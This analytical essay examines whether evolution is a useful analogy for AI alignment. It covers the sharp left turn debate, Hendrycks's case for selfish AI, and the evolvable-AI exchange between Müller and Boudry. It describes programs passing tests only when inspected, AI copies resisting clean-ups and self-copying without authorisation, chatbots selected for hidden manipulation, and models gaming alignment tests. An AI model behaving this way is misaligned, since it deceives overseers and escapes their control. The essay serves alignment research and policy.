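Humans are the only known case in which selection has produced a general intelligence, so much of the argument is about human goals. Hubinger and colleagues write that, roughly speaking, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on. Plants spread their genes through fixed responses. Humans can plan, but they seldom plan to spread their genes, and many choose not to have children.

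Contraception is the standard example. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* quotes Nate Soares's version in order to dispute it. In that version, apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't have been trying to spread their genes, because they had no such concept. Humans eventually understood the connection, but they invented condoms rather than pursuing genetic fitness for its own sake.

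Soares uses the example to support a prediction known as the *sharp left turn*, that an AI's abilities might suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour does not. Hubinger and colleagues rely on the example much less. They call it an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but don't expect it to withstand intense scrutiny.

### Whether training resembles evolution

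Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution works on two levels and that training an AI does not. Genes build a brain with a reward system, but they don't contain the person's values. The brain then learns throughout life. When the person dies, everything the brain has learned is lost, and evolution makes one small change to the genes.

At a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation. Culture let people pass some of this learning on to their children. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. He thinks this explains the sudden growth of human abilities, and that AI developers have no similar amount of wasted learning that they could start to preserve.

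His objection to the contraception example rests on the same view. He treats a hunter-gatherer and a modern city dweller as products of two separate training runs in different environments, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when a single trained system meets something new. To repeat evolution's result, he argues, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose rewards don't include human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and never intervene. He compares this to a car company that fits landmines instead of hubcaps, and says other car makers would learn little from the explosions.

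Pope's claim about separate training runs is slightly oversimplified. Many women who had grown up without the contraceptive pill began using it as adults, so the change didn't require a new generation to grow up with it. Pope can answer that people never stop learning, but developers may also keep training an AI after its release, so the line between training and use isn't sharp in either case. He is still right that we can't infer from the human example how often networks trained by gradient descent will learn the wrong goal. His objection doesn't apply to the red-door example, which has only one level of training and doesn't rely on biology.

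Pope's argument defends current AI training by showing how unlike evolution it is, so it can't also defend a plan to imitate evolution. Clune proposes an outer search that selects systems for how well they learn, which is close to the arrangement Pope compares to the landmines, though how close depends on the details. POET moved trained walkers between courses instead of discarding them, and designers can intervene whenever they like. Pope also mentions a well-known two-level method whose inner loop used only 10 to 40 times as much computation as its outer loop, and most of that inner-loop computation later turned out to be unnecessary.

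*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay from January 2026, adds that evolution faced an almost impossible task, because a genome would have to ensure that an adult wanted something highly abstract, whatever environment it had grown up in. Training sets the finished network's connections directly, so evolution's failure is very weak evidence that training will fail. This argument also depends on what people choose to evolve. If they evolve a network's weights, they change the finished network directly, as training does. But Channon's organisms carried rules for growing a network. If such an organism also learned during its life, it would be about as hard for its genome to fix what it came to want as it is for ours.

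### Whether humans are a failure at all

Others reject the example because they think evolution succeeded. *Evolution Solved Alignment* scores a typical great ape species at 1 for reproductive success and humans at more than 10,000. It argues that success depends on this score, not on whether people think about their genes. If intelligence usually stopped minds from serving reproduction, we should find traces of intelligent species that died out because they stopped breeding, but we don't.

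A commenter replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. Suppose the carriers of a gene always leave 5 per cent more offspring than everyone else, but its spread gradually reduces everyone's offspring by up to 20 per cent. The gene takes over because its carriers always have the advantage. By then each organism leaves 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 offspring for every one it left before, and the population is shrinking. The essay's author answered that selection also acts between groups and species, and that humans are a success on any reasonable measure.

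The author is right that human goals haven't ruined us in reproductive terms. But this is weak evidence, because we know of no other species, living or extinct, that built a technological civilisation. Humans also succeeded while selection was still acting on them. One commenter expects people who want more children to replace low-fertility groups, so that selection corrects the mismatch between human goals and reproduction. Another thinks culture may change too fast for that. For selection to correct AI systems in the same way, developers would have to keep control over which systems get copied, and they might lose it to a system cleverer than they are.

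*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes a more modest case for human success. It argues that most people want a future with people like themselves in it, and that passing on genes amounts to passing on traits. The essay distinguishes the gene as a unit of inheritance from the gene as a molecule. An animal could easily fill its cells with extra copies of its DNA, but this would not make it fitter. A reader pointed out that humans have far more babies than chance would predict but far fewer than they could, and that whether this counts as having the right goal is a matter of interpretation. A developer whose AI served its intended purpose only to that extent might not be satisfied.

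Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, has questioned whether selection had a goal to miss. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection is acting and is not something selection aims at. In different environments, selection favours thick fur, sharp eyesight or small bodies, and fitness summarises the outcome afterwards. In the philosophy of biology, *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports this view. It compares four major definitions of fitness and argues that under each, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. That would explain why one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

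Sotala's point refutes the idea that evolution gave humans an instruction that they disobeyed. It doesn't carry over to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, where the fitness function is a target and the evolved system can have a different goal. It does apply fully to a simulated world like Channon's, which has no fitness function, but there it supports the critics. If selection has no target, the minds it produces have no intended goal, and their makers have no standard for judging whether they succeeded.

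A weak form of the argument remains after these replies, and even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts it. If something selected for meeting a criterion has goals, meeting that criterion need not be one of them.

### Evidence from the models themselves

The same essay argues that the analogy with evolution may have been useful in 2005 but is now outdated, because researchers can study how trained models behave in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, knowing that most wars kill fewer than a million people is a reasonable basis for predicting the next war, but it would be absurd to use it to estimate the casualties of a war already under way, when even poor direct evidence about that war would be better.

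This is a sound rule about evidence, but the essay presents little of the evidence itself. Its main example is that language models can hold an intelligent conversation with little or no goal-directed behaviour, which would have surprised many people in 2015. That example is less relevant to coding agents like those in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which work towards a goal over many steps.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) respond to critics of their company's work who believe it will destroy the world. They complain that these critics have no standard argument or single text to answer, and they insist that only empirical evidence should count. A reader objected to that insistence. The disagreement is partly about which systems people have in mind. For language models that already exist, experiments should outweigh comparisons with apes. But nobody has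 evolved a general intelligence, so neither side can experiment on one. The nearest direct evidence comes from smaller evolved systems, where specification gaming is common.

The argument doesn't depend on the human example. One reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argued in general terms that you can't tell from a low training error how a network achieved it, so you can't say with confidence what it will do outside its training until you have studied it further. The red doors, evolution and Ellefsen's networks are all examples of this problem. Ellefsen's networks require no analogy, because the researchers could examine them and see what they had learned.

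Experiments on language models in 2025 and 2026 support some of this. They show specification gaming under both gradient-based training and evolutionary search, so the danger of an incomplete score no longer has to be inferred by analogy. They provide less evidence about inner goals, because a model that writes nonsense when rewarded for short answers is doing what its training rewarded and may have no lasting goal of its own. To show that it had one, researchers would have to find it pursuing the same goal in new situations, including some where doing so lowered its score.

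### Removing the objective

Open-ended methods have no fitness function, so there is no specification to exploit. Clune counts this in their favour because nobody has to define intelligence in order to get it. But it also means that nobody has specified what goals the resulting intelligence should have, and something other than a stated objective will determine which agents survive.

The rules for mating and killing in Channon's world favoured killers, although he had not chosen killing as a goal. Clune expects his own route to produce an AI that is less likely to share our values.

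Ofria's experiment suggests that a filter added afterwards may not be enough. His programs competed mainly by copying themselves, and he used the test only to remove the ones he didn't want. Competition still rewarded faster copying, so selection favoured programs that were fast everywhere except in the test. Someone who evolved agents in a competitive world and discarded the violent ones might likewise get agents that were peaceful only when inspected. Ofria found a filter that worked, but he could measure copying speed exactly, and violence or dishonesty would be much harder to measure.

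A defender of open-ended evolution could reply that it makes sense to postpone the question. Turing planned to find a good child machine and then educate it, and Hillis wanted to grow an artificial ape before people taught it their songs. On this view, evolution supplies the ability to learn, and people supply the goals later. Yudkowsky rejected such plans in a 2008 essay, arguing that friendliness can't be added to a finished design. Yet AI companies now do something similar when they train a model to predict text and then train it to be helpful.

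The comparison favours language models, however. Pope argues that current models get their values and goal-directed behaviour much more from their training data than from their architecture. That data is mostly human writing, which is full of descriptions of what people want and disapprove of, so later training can build on what the model has already learned about them. An agent that evolved among simulated predators would have habits that helped it survive there. Its teachers would first have to get it to understand them, and then work against those habits.

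### Writing the goal by hand, or teaching it

If selection can't supply the goal, people might specify it directly. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky tried to describe the design features and mental architecture that would make an AI benevolent. This approach is attractive because a goal written in code doesn't have to be inferred from rewards. The rules of chess define a win exactly, so a hand-written chess program can search for a win and nothing else. In principle, writing the goal in code would remove the gap between the objective people specify and the one the system pursues.

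Selection doesn't make a goal any easier to specify. A fitness function is a hand-written goal, and Krcah needed more than two attempts to define jumping. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives larger examples of the same failure. An AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and one that valued presses of a reward button might fill it with stored numbers representing total reward.

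Colin Allen doubted that engineering and evolution differ as much as Yudkowsky implied. In a response published with Yudkowsky's chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* in 2012, he pointed out that engineers also inherit earlier designs, modify them and test the results, with no guarantee of reaching the best one. He complained that Yudkowsky warned against choosing the wrong target, and against trusting a system outside the conditions of its tests, without saying where to begin. The complaint is still fair because nobody has built a general AI around a hand-written goal, so that approach has no successes to compare with the failures of selection.

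Human feedback avoids the need for a complete definition of the goal. Bill Hibbard proposed an early version in 2001, in which machines would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language and treat it as a reward. Yudkowsky's objection that such a machine might fill space with tiny smiley faces became the standard one. Hibbard later replaced his plan with a two-layer system, in which people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. AI companies use a version in which people compare a model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

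Human feedback has an advantage over a fixed score, because people can recognise failures they didn't foresee. Anyone watching Krcah's creatures would have seen that they weren't jumping, even though his formula scored them as jumpers. But people can judge only what they can see and understand, so they might have rewarded the cheat if it had been hidden in a long program or a plausible argument. Feedback also comes from particular cases, so a model may learn the wrong feature of those cases, such as "red" when its teachers meant "door".

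Pope expects methods of training or checking a model's behaviour to hold up fairly well as models improve. He listed eight such methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and saw no pair in which the advance would ruin the method. He thought ordinary engineering could fix smaller conflicts, and urged researchers to test the pairs. He was more worried about models that repeatedly refine their own training data, because the feedback loop might carry the models away from human values. The evolving reviewers and writers of the Red Queen Gödel Machine form a related loop.

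A team could also apply selection after human feedback, for example by using an evolution strategy to improve a finished model. Abdi and colleagues and Ba and colleagues disagree about whether this makes models forget other skills. Both studies measured skills, but a model might keep its arithmetic and lose its honesty, or the reverse. A fitness function that rewards only correct answers does nothing to preserve what the model learned from earlier feedback, so anyone who trained a model this way would need to recheck its behavior.

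## Evolution of AI systems with and without a human breeder

Natural selection can act on products as well as organisms, and it can start without anybody running an evolutionary algorithm. Traits that lead to copying can become more common whether or not anybody wanted them. This is a reason to doubt the argument that AI systems will not seek power because natural selection did not make them. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made that argument in 2019, and *Instrumental succession* draws a similar contrast between the evolutionary history of humans and the engineered history of AI.

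### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions that together are enough for natural selection: individuals must vary, their differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness must be heritable. *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, quotes them in full. An evolutionary algorithm follows the pattern Lewontin described, but he left open where the variation comes from and who or what does the selecting.

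Present AI systems easily meet the first two conditions, since there are many models and people use some far more than others. They meet the third, heredity, to varying degrees. It is strongest among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Fine-tuning starts with all of a model's parameters and usually changes them only a little. Heredity is weaker when a company trains a new model from scratch and carries over only code, data and design ideas. The company then does the reproducing. Boudry and Friederich point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

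AI systems undergo natural selection in Lewontin's sense, but so do many ordinary products on a free market. Knowing that something meets Lewontin's conditions isn't enough to predict which traits will spread.

### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits. In nature, species that are selfish towards other species typically have an advantage over those that are altruistic. Altruism evolves mainly among relatives or where the helper gets something back, and Hendrycks thinks neither condition is likely to protect people from machines that surpass them in every kind of thinking. AI systems can also copy themselves much faster than animals breed, so selection could change them quickly.

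*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, describes selfish traits as those that expand AI's influence at the expense of humans. By this standard, an AI that helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors behaves selfishly, even without intending to, because people then have less control.

Boudry and Friederich use a stronger sense of "selfish", in which a self-aware AI is selfish if its own survival is among its unconditional goals, regardless of what its designers wanted. A popular coding assistant whose programs nobody can follow might be selfish in the first sense but not the second. It could still do harm, but its popularity does not imply that it would resist being switched off.

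### Darwinian spaces and domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But they argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and object that Hendrycks draws conclusions from the most Darwinian kind. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, from a 2009 book, of a *Darwinian space* with a dimension for each important way evolving populations differ, such as how accurately individuals are copied, how smooth the fitness landscape is, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Typical organisms lie close together in this space, while marginal cases lie further away. These include most computer viruses, which copy themselves but don't mutate, and empires, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing.

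Boudry and Friederich add further dimensions when they compare AI with typical organisms:

| Dimension | Typical Darwinian evolution | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including new designs from scratch |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Ideas also pass between unrelated lineages |
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation and recombination | Engineers who can partly predict the effects |
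| Selection | Blind | Guided by people with preferences |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important, and compare it with the breeding of animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are borderline, because most choose their own mates. Dogs have evolved by selection as much as wolves have, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders prevented aggressive dogs from reproducing. Companies likewise have reasons to drop AI systems that seem deceitful or domineering. Animals that escape and breed on their own *go feral*, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral AI systems could be a grave danger.

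They also warn that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. Breeders have produced vicious dogs on purpose, and an army could breed dangerous AI weapons in the same way.

The framework shows that Lewontin's conditions cover very different processes, but a population can be far from the Darwinian paradigm and still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich write that natural selection has less effect when lineages share improvements. But bacteria share genes in this way, which helps them become resistant to antibiotics. Large, well-aimed changes could also spread a harmful trait faster than small random ones. Only the last row of the table gives a reason to expect harmless systems, and that reason depends on what the people selecting the systems want and can detect.

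### The paper on evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish two ways this could happen. In the *breeder scenario*, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In the *ecosystem scenario*, selection arises from open environments, and a system's fitness is how well it spreads.

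Tierra, a virtual computer on which self-copying programs competed, is a small, enclosed example of evolution without a human breeder. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* summarises Müller and colleagues' interpretation of it. Parasites emerged, followed by hyperparasites that exploited them, and later by cooperative programs, which cheats then invaded. Tom Ray, Tierra's designer, had not written any of this into a fitness function. Müller and colleagues conclude that selfish behaviour is the default when copying, heredity, variation and selection come together in an ecosystem.

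They use other examples from biology to argue that evolved AI could be dangerous without being very intelligent or meaning any harm. The rabies virus changes the behaviour of mammals, which are far more intelligent, in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier life. AI could also harm people by using resources they need. In a statement titled *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that any efficient self-replicator will sooner or later divert resources vital to us.

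Müller and colleagues also argue that imperfect control selects for escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a program are loose on the internet, and one in 10,000 has an inherited trait that gives it a 50 per cent chance of surviving a clean-up that destroys 99.9 per cent of the others. About 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 resistant ones remain, so the resistant share has risen from 0.01 to nearly 5 per cent. If the survivors multiply back to a million and the clean-up is repeated, about 96 per cent of the remaining copies will be resistant. An almost perfect measure can therefore quickly stop working, provided that a resistant variant already exists and some copies survive each clean-up.

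AI might also evolve faster than organisms. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of evolution: Darwinian, which selects among existing variants; Lamarckian, in which later systems inherit what earlier ones learned; and agent-directed, in which the agents control how much effort goes into searching for improvements. Lamarckian inheritance is easy for AI because a company can copy a trained model with everything it has learned. Agent-directed evolution matters most for human control because the agents take over part of the breeder's work.

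Above all, Müller and colleagues recommend that humans keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. The clean-up example shows why they want control to be complete. Open-weight models make this hard to achieve because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. In practice, a rule could cover new releases and forbid systems that copy themselves without permission. Boudry, who disputes much of the paper, agrees that such systems should probably be banned.

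### Why breeding for intelligence may be different

Müller and colleagues think domestication is a misleading comparison even while people remain in charge. Farmers selected for traits such as milk yield and fruit size, which don't affect anyone's ability to control the animal or plant. People control other species largely because people are more intelligent. AI developers select for intelligence, so if they succeed, they may lose the advantage that made breeding possible.

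In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people have been improving chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example is weak, because a chess program has no conception of itself or of the people who run it. Boudry and Friederich make this point themselves in their paper, and also report that many expect developers to build systems with this kind of awareness because such systems are more powerful. But Boudry is right that intelligence and the desire to escape are separate traits. Müller and colleagues give a good reason to think that breeding will make AI more able to evade control, but a weaker reason to think that AI will try to do so.

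Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, testers who try it 10,000 times have only about a one in ten chance of seeing the failure. With a million uses a day, the failure would happen about ten times a day.

An AI might also hide its faults from the breeder. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is nearly circular, because an AI that deceives people to protect its selfish goals must already have them. Their reply is a sound objection to the claim that selection by people would create selfishness in the first place, but it doesn't cover deception without a motive. Ofria's programs, for example, stopped copying themselves when he tested them, although they had no intentions.

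### Selection after release

Most AI companies train their models by gradient descent, but the models still undergo selection after release. Customers adopt some and abandon others, and developers build on the ones that do well. Hendrycks's argument therefore applies to language models as much as to evolved systems.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that, because selection acts on released AI systems, it favours selfish ones. Which systems spread depends on who copies them. If people do, a system can spread by being useful and obedient, and one that works against its users will probably lose them. A wild animal that takes food from others may leave more offspring, but greed helps a chatbot spread only if it leads people to make more copies of it.

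Müller and colleagues reply that there are many selectors with different aims. A company may select for docility, while a platform that uses the company's model selects for holding attention and criminals select for skill at breaking into computers. Open-weight models are cheap to copy and change, so in their view the process looks more like ecology than animal breeding. Boudry answers that domestication has usually had many breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without thinking, and produced many kinds of crops and dogs. He regards addictive or criminal AI as the result of human intentions, much like cigarettes.

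This is a good reply to the claim that AI systems will all converge on a desire for dominance. It is less reassuring about selfishness in Hendrycks's weaker sense, because customers can collectively select for something that none of them wants. Suppose a companion chatbot keeps more subscribers if it subtly discourages them from seeing friends. Even if the company never asked for this and tested for obvious manipulation, versions that manipulated people in ways the test missed would still do better, as Ofria's programs did. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that market competition can have results nobody intended, but they don't think it has to produce the dispositions that blind selection does.

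### How close the ecosystem scenario is

Hendrycks thinks competition between companies already amounts to Darwinian selection. Müller and colleagues say only that research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario, and they cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite themselves. Boudry objects that people chose the benchmarks that determine which of these agents reproduce. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models this intermediate arrangement, in which people control the fitness function and the programs determine what their descendants are like. People can reject any descendant, but can choose only among those the programs produce.

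According to The Brighter Side of News, the April paper also cautions that AI systems still depend on people for maintenance and that known agents can't fully replicate themselves. By July, Müller and colleagues were citing two preprints as evidence that AI systems had copied themselves without explicit instructions and had made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They add that this ability did not evolve, but that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

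Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, but doubts that this would be the end of the world. He compares them to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a catastrophe, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. However, parasites depend on living hosts, and AI would depend on people only as long as it needed them to run its hardware. One of Boudry's readers pointed out that feral dogs keep many traits people bred into them, so escaped AI might stay fairly docile at first. How long this lasted would depend on how fast the AI evolved.

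Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. They argue that because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, regulators should prepare for the worst one that experts consider possible. This is a reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it isn't evidence that the ecosystem scenario is any closer.

### Telling domestication from uncontrolled selection

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to ask whether a system can become a lineage. They would check for five things:

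- It can copy itself or start new instances without help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something varies them, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
- Benchmarks, sales, survival or some other pressure selects among the variants.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser, a command line or cloud computing.

They would also require developers to keep records of each system's descent and to test whether it can be shut down.

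The Darwin Gödel Machine arguably has all five properties, but people still control which of its agents reproduce. The checklist can therefore be used to identify a lineage, but not to tell whether people have lost control of it.

Trying to stop a lineage of AI systems would give the clearest evidence of whether people still control its selection. If developers withdraw a variant and its copies disappear, they do. If copies persist on computers where nobody authorised them to run, and inherited differences affect which ones persist, people no longer control selection. A single unauthorised copy would be a serious security failure, but it would not be evolution until it had varied descendants.

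It is harder to tell whether breeders who are still in control are getting what they want. Boudry cites a report that models have been scoring better on alignment tests, and calls this "domestication working as advertised." Scores would rise either if models were becoming more obedient or if developers were selecting models that behave well only when tested. To tell these apart, researchers could check the models' behaviour in ordinary use and on tests that nobody had used to train or choose them. The breeding is working if behaviour improves there too, and not only on the familiar tests.
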